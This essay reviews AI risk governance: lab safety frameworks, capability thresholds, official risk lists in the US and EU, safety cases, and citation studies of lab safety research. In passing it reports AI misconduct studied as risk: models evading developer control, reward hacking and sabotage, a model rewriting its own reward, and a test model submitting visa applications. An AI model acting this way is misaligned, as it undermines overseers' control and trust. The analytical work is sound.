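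The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause automatically if it lacked the required safeguards. In February 2026, the company changed this by separating what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This may well be right, but it means that a worrying test result no longer determines what happens to the model, because the decision also depends on what other companies are doing. Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that such frameworks have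 served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so weakening a voluntary promise may matter outside the company too.

Even a precise threshold is of little use if the tests don't detect when a model crosses it. Test results are only a lower limit on how dangerous a model is, because a model that failed a test might have passed if the testers had found the right approach. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it considerably better at some tasks.

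Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express this mathematically. They place danger on a single scale, with the threshold at *y\** and the model's true level at *y*. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the stretch between the two, with sensitivity *k*, the chance that they have detected the crossing is

1 − e^(−k(y − y\*)).

The chance of detection is zero at the threshold and rises as the model moves further past it. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the tests have a 39% chance of catching a model that is one unit over the threshold and an 86% chance of catching one that is four units over. More sensitive tests shorten the delay in detection but don't remove it. This is an argument for setting thresholds well below the level that would be intolerable. The percentages are only illustrations, because real dangers don't fall on a single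 scale.

### How companies justify their lists

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the 12 frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The researchers work at SaferAI, which rates companies' management of AI risk. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention it, 50% if it gave decent information with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher did the initial scoring for three areas and another for the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency.

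Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

The assessment scores only what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document can score higher than a careful one with a vague document. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

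Their findings on which risks companies chose to monitor are harder to dismiss. Nine of the 12 companies monitored between two and four areas, usually some combination of cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left other risks out. Cohere did explain why it excluded autonomous replication, saying that research on it lacked mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would happen. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover risks that nobody had thought of yet.

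OpenAI and Meta published general tests for deciding which risks to include, along with their final lists. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or irremediable. But neither company explained why the risks it excluded failed these tests.

### Emotional dependence

The woman described earlier, who talks to a chatbot every evening and stops seeing her friends, is a hard case for this approach. Her chatbot only has to hold a pleasant conversation, remember what she said yesterday and be available at midnight, which ordinary chatbots can already do. A test for dangerous capabilities would find nothing new, and no threshold would stop the chatbot's release.

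The danger of dependence on a chatbot comes from exposure and design. Suppose one user in 1,000 becomes seriously dependent. A pre-release trial with 500 people would have about a 61% chance of including no such case, and a single case would prove little because some people become isolated without using a chatbot. If 200 million people then used the same model, 200,000 of them would become dependent.

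Companies could study after release whether a model's personality makes users dependent on it. If a company gave 100,000 users a version with a companion-like personality and another 100,000 a plainer one, and found 200 cases of dependence in the first group and 100 in the second, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But the company would have to look for these cases, and some of its users would come to harm during the study. An outside evaluator with a few weeks' access to the model couldn't run such a study.

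The capability approach could cover dependence by treating it as a form of manipulation, which is on Shevlane and colleagues' list and in Google DeepMind's framework. This works if the chatbot talks the woman out of seeing her friends, but not if she simply finds it easier company than they are, because then it hasn't persuaded her of anything. Dependence also poorly meets the tests OpenAI and Meta use to decide which harms to include, since it develops slowly and many people could presumably recover from it. These tests can therefore exclude a harm that gradually reaches 200,000 people while including a sudden harm that is much less likely.

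Defenders of the approach can fairly say that it was never meant to cover everything. Shevlane and colleagues put structural risks out of scope, and Anthropic's policy refers readers to the company's separate rules on use and its research on societal impacts. But those other efforts seldom have thresholds, so a finding about loneliness leads to a research paper rather than to a procedure like the one the company has published for findings about bioweapons.

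Thresholds can also depend on how people use a model. The Seoul commitments let companies define them by "deployment contexts" as well as by capabilities. In Anthropic's current policy, one threshold for sabotage depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and how much access they give it. A company could write a similar rule for companionship, for example by promising an independent study once a million people were talking to its chatbot for more than two hours a day. The company would know from its usage figures when that happened.

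## Official lists of AI risks

A company or government has to decide which risks to look for before it can set a threshold. Official lists of these risks vary widely, even within the US government. One agency published a list of twelve risks in 2024, and a White House task force chose three areas in 2026.

### Long lists and short ones

NIST's generative AI profile, known as NIST AI 600-1, lists twelve risks. The agency published it in July 2024 as a supplement to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, with just over 200 suggested actions. The risks include help with weapons and hacking, but also bias, invented facts, leaks of personal data, environmental damage, copyright infringement and abusive sexual images. The "human-AI configuration" category includes emotional entanglement with a chatbot, so a company that followed the profile would have a reason to consider a user who stops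 seeing her friends.

NIST's profile leaves out loss of control. It covers only risks for which there was already empirical evidence, and excludes speculative risks from more advanced systems. Testers of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, try to find a danger before anyone has been harmed.

On the same day, the US AI Safety Institute released the first draft of its misuse guidance, NIST AI 800-1, which it revised in January 2025. The drafts deal only with deliberate misuse, such as weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. They advise developers to predict dangerous capabilities before building a model, measure them, and hold back the release if they can't manage the risk. Labs' own frameworks contain similar steps. Almost any organisation that uses generative AI could apply the profile from the same agency, but the misuse guidance was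 for the few that build the largest models.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a much shorter list and the force of law. It concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

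- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. SB 53 therefore largely turns the labs' existing practice into a legal duty, and it keeps the same scope. The definition requires a single incident, so it would exclude a chatbot that contributed to one death a week, even after 52 deaths in a year. California dealt with that kind of harm in a separate law, SB 243, which the governor signed a few weeks later. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

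Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit. The report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, imposes no duties. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first edition, published in January 2025, had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second, published in February 2026, concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It drops those sections and adds one on human autonomy, which discusses people who become attached to AI companions. Dropping the bias section brought the report closer to the labs' list of risks, but covering dependence on AI moved it further from that list.

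International standards mostly lack a fixed list of this kind. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how a company manages AI. Under both, an organisation works out its own risks from objectives such as fairness, privacy and safety. Both date from 2023 and, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a particular task. The European committees CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk because of how they are used, such as hiring software. For these systems, the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the model that marks down applicants from ordinary universities is a central case.

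### How the EU code sorted its risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is unusually easy to study because its drafters published each version. The AI Office had appointed independent experts, many of them academics, to write a code that would make part of the AI Act usable. The Act requires providers of the most powerful models to assess *systemic risk*, which it defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must also have a significant impact, either through the models' reach or through effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

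In November 2024, the first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft, a month later, split the risks into two tiers. Companies would have to assess the risks in the upper tier. The lower tier listed "additional risks for consideration", including risks to infrastructure and fundamental rights.

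The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the upper tier to the optional list, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional*. That left four compulsory risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The long optional list also included child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, threats to democratic processes, financial instability, environmental damage and animal welfare.

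Several groups objected to the draft code. CAIDP, a policy research centre that had taken part in the drafting, complained that the draft had downgraded rights to an option. The Center for Democracy and Technology published a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), in which organisations told the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen that the code could not abandon protections for children. Hugging Face, which hosts models that anyone can download, criticised the drafters in its *EU AI Act* (2025) for keeping "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and for weakening transparency, which smaller developers rely on.

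The legal dispute was over the words "specific to". The drafters seem to have reasoned that a risk is systemic only if it comes from abilities unique to the most advanced models. A small model can reject women's job applications as unfairly as a large one, but it can't help design a pathogen. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this reading too narrow because it requires a causal link between capability and harm. It cited Recital 110 of the Act, an explanatory passage that lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) added that risks to rights depend on how companies train and adjust a general-purpose model, so its developer is well placed to reduce them.

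The wording of the definition supported the drafters, but Recital 110 suggests that legislators thought discrimination could sometimes qualify. A powerful model can also make discrimination worse without being more biased than a weak one. If thousands of employers build their hiring tools on the same model, an error about one applicant may lead all of them to reject that person, whereas an error in one employer's own software affects only applications to that employer.

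The final version appeared on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) no longer has an optional list. A company that signs must consider all five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, with examples that include discrimination, privacy, public mental health and sexual images made without consent. It then decides which of them are systemic risks of its own model, and describes to the AI Office how it identified them. It must always assess the four risks that were compulsory in March. The objectors therefore succeeded in making companies consider other risks, but each company still decides whether to treat those risks as systemic.

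The table compares this outcome with the other lists. "Mandatory" in the EU column means mandatory for companies that sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. "Optional" means the document is voluntary guidance.

| Risk | EU code, final text | California's SB 53 | NIST AI 600-1 | NIST AI 800-1, drafts | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
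| CBRN weapons | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional | Covered, mainly biological and chemical |
| Cyberattacks | Mandatory | Mandatory, if the model acts without meaningful oversight | Optional | Optional | Covered |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory | Absent | Absent | Covered |
| Manipulation of the public | Mandatory | Absent | Optional | Absent | Covered |
| Discrimination | Company decides | Absent | Optional | Absent | No section of its own |
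| Sexual images of children, or made without consent | Company decides | Absent | Optional | Optional | Covered |
| Emotional dependence | Company decides | Absent | Optional | Absent | Covered |

The two documents with legal weight are also the closest to the labs' frameworks. The text of the EU code contains some evidence of where its ideas came from. Its final chapter lists capabilities that can give rise to systemic risk, including long-horizon planning, self-replication, automating AI research and knowing when a test is under way. Most of these were in the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues, more than half of whom worked at frontier labs.

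For manipulation, by contrast, an official list may have influenced a lab. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. The EU's drafters still kept manipulation on their compulsory list, and two months after the final text appeared, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework, though it may have had other reasons for doing so.

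The labs had opportunities to argue their case. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national governments, and said the chairs planned to invite civil society groups and other businesses to further workshops. Because both sides had workshops, it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

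### From safety to security

Politicians changed the remits of the British and American institutes in 2025, and they gave their reasons in public.

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at a security conference in Munich. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

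Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). He also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through its AI assurance work and the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

"Always" is an exaggeration. A year earlier, the institute had published its test of whether a model gave different career advice to richer and poorer teenagers. eWeek also noted that the institute's stated goal in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" about the loss of bias from the remit, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle's statement partly addressed this, but the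 Fairness Innovation Challenge was a small grant competition, a weak substitute for an institute with privileged access to unreleased models.

The institute's work changed less than the announcement implied. It kept studying persuasion and emotional dependence, so bias seems to have been the main topic it dropped. Fraud and child abuse images became more prominent in its remit, and the labs' frontier frameworks don't usually cover either.

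The same announcement included a partnership between the government and Anthropic, with a friendly quotation from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nothing in the official statements indicates that Anthropic helped to choose the new remit, and there is a simpler political explanation. Three days before Kyle's speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Kyle didn't give this as a reason, but a British minister who wanted to keep working with Washington had good cause to avoid the word "safety".

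On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would still test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, check adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert foreign influence, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

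Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was right about the tests, which continued. But the institute also has to promote American products abroad, which gives it a reason to present those products' test results favourably, and Carvao's concern applies to that incentive.

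The month after Lutnick's statement, the White House listed the subjects the government was giving up, which Lutnick had not done. In its AI Action Plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. These correspond to information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias, three of the twelve risks in NIST AI 600-1. The instruction matches the administration's treatment of universities and energy policy at the time, so it can be explained without the labs' framing of safety.

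The second American renaming had even less to do with risk. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST edited its main page on AI the next day, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reported that the department extended the change to emails, speeches and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. CAISI, probably because of the same order, had become CAISSI by 12 October, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses the new name. The wording of the centre's stated testing priorities is the same as in June 2025.

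Who controls the centre may be changing more than what it is responsible for. Reuters described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and in November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

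At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives the report's three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and dual-use applications
- model control and accountability.

The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but that the Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The first incident the task force took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

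Most of this list could have come from a lab's framework. It leaves out bias, manipulation of the public and emotional dependence. Yet Andrew Ferguson, who represents the Federal Trade Commission on the task force, leads an agency that in 2025 ordered seven companies to explain how they check the effects of companion chatbots on children. Trump has said that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. If the final recommendations go beyond the three subjects, that would suggest these groups had some influence.

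### A ban that no framework called for

The EU's newest AI prohibition has little connection to the labs' lists. Around the start of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women and some of children. Legislators then added a ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It covers "nudification" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

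A test for dangerous capabilities would probably not have predicted this, because editing a photograph is an ordinary ability, as is keeping a lonely person company. Campaigners had warned about this risk in March 2025, when the code's third draft made considering it optional. Within two years an outright ban covered it, which suggests that a visible scandal with identifiable victims can matter more than a place on an expert list.

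No comparable scandal has drawn attention to discrimination lately. The Digital Omnibus that banned nudification apps also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties are the EU's main answer to the biased hiring model. The Commission delayed them partly because CEN and CENELEC had not finished the standards. Leaving discrimination out of the code's four compulsory risks would be easier to defend if the duties that address it were already in force.

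### Safety cases and older ways of managing risk

AI labs have borrowed some ideas from industries with a much longer experience of accidents. One is the *safety case*, which sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they spread to fields such as healthcare and high-rise buildings. In 2024, researchers proposed them for frontier AI, and UK AISI made them a research programme. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

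Suppose a lab wants to release a model that is good at biology. Its safety case might claim that the model can't significantly help a novice make a weapon. The argument would be that a novice must complete several difficult steps and that the model doesn't make the hardest step easier. The evidence would be a trial in which people with the model did no better at that step than people without it.

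Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that safety cases for frontier AI mostly skip questions that an aircraft engineer would ask. For example, the engineer would ask whether the lab considered leaving papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and who decided against it. They would also ask who will read incident reports six months after release, and whether that person can withdraw the model. A traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas the AI version is usually an argument about a finished model at the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the planes didn't crash in testing.

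They also find faults in how the arguments are built. One template by researchers at UK AISI goes straight from the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports the claim. That explanation is needed, since a model can fail a hacking test because it is harmless or because the testers gave it poor tools.

These criticisms matter because the argument for using safety cases in AI rests largely on their record in other fields. If the labs leave out the parts that earned that record, it is weak evidence of how well the AI version will work. An engine's designer knows what each part is for, but nobody designs a language model's abilities one at a time, so the labs have a partial excuse for relying more on test results. But the choice of training data and the plan for withdrawing a model are ordinary management decisions that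 a lab could document today.

Even the traditional version can fail by producing what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that merely confirm what a company had already decided. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about the labs and would prefer that they concentrate on collecting evidence.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a wider gap between frontier practice and established risk management. The 29 researchers, none of whom lists a frontier lab as an employer, examined each of the usual stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding which are acceptable, and reducing the rest. The first problem arises in planning, because the standards start from a product's intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Labs tend to start instead with a short list of dangers, and SaferAI, which rated their frameworks, found that none has a good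 process for discovering others.

The older standards also define risk differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which explains how to address safety in standards, defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A capability threshold leaves out probability because it rests on the assumption that someone will misuse the model.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to 100,000 deaths, and another contributes to ten deaths every year. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year. An engineer following Guide 51 would put them on the same chart, but might still decide to deal with the first model sooner because a disaster that large would be so hard to recover from. A capability threshold would probably cover only the first model. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and for a real model nobody could say whether such an estimate was too high or too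 low by a factor of a hundred, whereas the ten deaths a year could be counted if someone had the job of doing so.

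## What citation counts show

The people who draft official lists of AI risks rely on published research, so the labs could influence those lists without lobbying. Several research groups have tried to measure this influence by counting papers and their citations.

*A Narrowing of AI Research?*, published by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, found that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university research but drew more citations. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning, the data-intensive approach behind today's language models, and did less work on health and on the social and ethical effects of AI. Michael Färber and Lazaros Tampakis found in 2023 that universities still wrote the vast majority of AI papers, but papers with a company author received significantly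 more citations.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) compared papers by funding source. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. These citations raise a company's total but are poor evidence of influence outside the industry.

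### Companies and universities

Unlike those studies, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) separated safety research from the rest of AI. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at five companies or six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so the study divides credit using *fractional authorship*. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI and the paper has 200 citations, OpenAI gets half a paper and 100 citations. The table shows the results for all generative AI research.

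| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Meta | 64 | 12,584 | 196 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 11,973 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Companies without Google DeepMind | 558 | 50,392 | 90 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies' papers received about one and a half times as many citations. Company papers averaged 78 citations each, and university papers averaged 22.

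Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, accounts for 58% of the companies' citations. Without Google, the other four companies have fewer total citations than the universities, but their average rises to 90 per paper, so they still lead on that measure. Microsoft does not share this lead, averaging 32 citations per paper, barely more than the University of Washington's 30.

A few famous papers can also distort these averages. The data lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT possible and had about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues say in a note that they have only an earlier version, with no citation count. Adding the paper would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to about 470. The omission understates the companies' lead, so it doesn't undermine the main result. But an average that one paper can change this much is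 a poor guide to how often a typical OpenAI paper is cited.

### Safety papers by category

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Their lead mostly disappears when safety papers are counted instead, although Google DeepMind still published more than any single university. Safety made up about 17% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

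Strauss and colleagues had a language model sort the safety papers into eight categories, using titles and abstracts:

- The companies' lead in citations came mainly from alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) and from testing and evaluation. Their work on both grew quickly.
- Universities were far more prominent in ethics and bias.
- Companies gave consistently low priority to policy and to harms that appear once people are using a product. They published little on the safety of AI agents.
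- Google DeepMind had a noticeable number of papers on privacy and security, which matter to a company that sells cloud services.

According to the study's summary, research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". The results support a weaker claim, that the two groups differ greatly.

The categories also affect who appears to neglect which topics. Each paper could go into only one category, and the instructions put reward hacking under alignment, so a lab's paper on reward hacking adds to a category in which companies lead. The instructions put sycophancy under harms from products in use, but the language model classified several papers on it under alignment and other categories.

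### A small gap on high-risk uses

To get round this problem, Strauss and colleagues also searched all the titles and abstracts for words about high-risk uses and harms. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6% of the universities' output). Dividing their counts for each topic by each group's total gives a rate for that topic.

| Topic | Company papers | Per 1,000 | University papers | Per 1,000 |
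|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 5.9 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 5.2 | 53 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 5.9 | 36 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 15.7 | 28 | 7.8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 4.6 | 15 | 4.2 |
| Behavioural risks | 6 | 3.9 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 3.3 | 16 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.8 |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies "severely neglect" these risks, but by their own figures the universities neglect them almost as much. If the five companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 26 more papers in total over just more than five years. Most of the shortfall is in medicine, misinformation and finance. The companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate and about behavioural risks at nearly the same rate.

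The behavioural group has the strangest count, with only six company papers. That is implausibly low for a group that includes reward hacking, which the labs have studied since 2016. The search words were sycophancy, addiction and persuasion, with variants of each, and "reward-hacking". Researchers usually write that term as two words, so a search that took the hyphen literally would have missed most of their work on it. The search words for medicine, which included "hospital" and "clinician", would also miss a paper that mentioned only patients. Gaps like these affect companies and universities alike, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the totals.

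According to Strauss and colleagues, none of the behavioural papers in the sample, from companies or universities, covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Neither group's papers therefore address cases like that of the woman who stops seeing her friends.

### From citations to an agenda

The citation figures are evidence that people who write about generative AI often cite the companies' work. That is a weaker claim than "Corporate AI labs now set the agenda", a heading that the authors' research group, the AI Disclosures Project (2025), used in its summary of the study.

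Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to criticise them. If 100 university researchers test a lab's new model for racial bias and each cites the paper that introduced the model, the lab gains 100 citations, even though the researchers chose a subject on which the lab publishes little. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their count doesn't measure originality, and that academics often establish the ideas that companies then refine.

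The six behavioural papers from companies had 581 citations, while the 16 from universities had 198. The companies lead by citations in a subject they neglect, according to the same study. Both findings can be true, because a company can publish little on a subject and still produce the best-known papers on it.

A better test would track topics over time. If the labs set the agenda, university researchers should move towards a topic after the labs take it up, and more than they would have anyway. Strauss and colleagues don't run this test. They did find that universities kept working on ethics and bias while companies did little, which suggests some independence. They also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups, though they note that researchers constantly move between them. Even if university researchers did take up a topic after the labs, the labs might not be the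 cause. The release of ChatGPT, for example, could have led both groups to study jailbreaks for their own reasons.

Transformer describes a case that comes closer to showing how an agenda spreads: the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge "misguided" and traced it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grant-makers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisers had pushed some academics into the field. If so, a lab and associated funders made the subject attractive, students asked to work on it, and their supervisors followed. This is testimony from a few people, one of them a critic of the field, but unlike a citation count, it describes researchers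 changing their topics.

*IEEE Access* has since published the study, after peer review, as *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026). The new version labels the 1,178 papers "risk and reliability" research instead of safety and reliability research. Both totals are unchanged and the data still end in March 2025, so it doesn't show how the balance has changed since then.

### What the labs publish on safety

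*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reviews the labs' own papers more closely. It covers technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each paper to the approach it fits best.

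| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 |

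*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counts 80 papers in nine approaches, but the summary on IAPS's web page for the report still gives the old count of 61 papers in eight. The old count is wrong because a fault in the researchers' code excluded some preprints. The researchers finished a corrected version on 25 September 2024.

Even the count of 80 understates what the labs know. The review leaves out unpublished work and blog posts that the companies don't present as papers. It also missed some of DeepMind's research on interactions between AI systems, partly because the titles lacked the right keywords. Because it covers only large-scale risks, it can't show whether the labs neglected bias.

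Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by asking what a company gains from each kind of research. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot much more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to work on it. Safety evaluations can reassure customers and regulators, and a company that develops its own can shape them to suit itself. Interpretability fits this account less well, since its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than its incentives.

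They also made a forecast that can now be checked. It concerned *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving people, so that they can study it, much as biologists study disease in mice. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this work because it brings bad publicity, could encourage regulation, and might make a company liable for dangers it had documented. They made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the method.

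The forecast was right to make an exception, as Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking and sabotage shows. But OpenAI also published work of this kind in June 2025, after its researchers trained models to give wrong answers on narrow subjects and studied why the models then misbehaved more widely. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic about companies in general, although two examples don't show how much of their research now takes this form. It probably gave too little weight to the credit a lab can gain among researchers and officials by finding a danger first. The starting figure of one paper was also low, partly because each paper was counted in only one category. For example, Delaney and colleagues place an Anthropic study, in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward, under power-seeking, but note that it overlaps with model organisms.

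### Research outside peer review

Citation counts work best in fields where researchers publish in journals and conference proceedings, but much AI safety research is published elsewhere. Strauss and colleagues added research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites to their data, but had no equivalent data for posts on web forums such as LessWrong. They also left out the labs' system cards.

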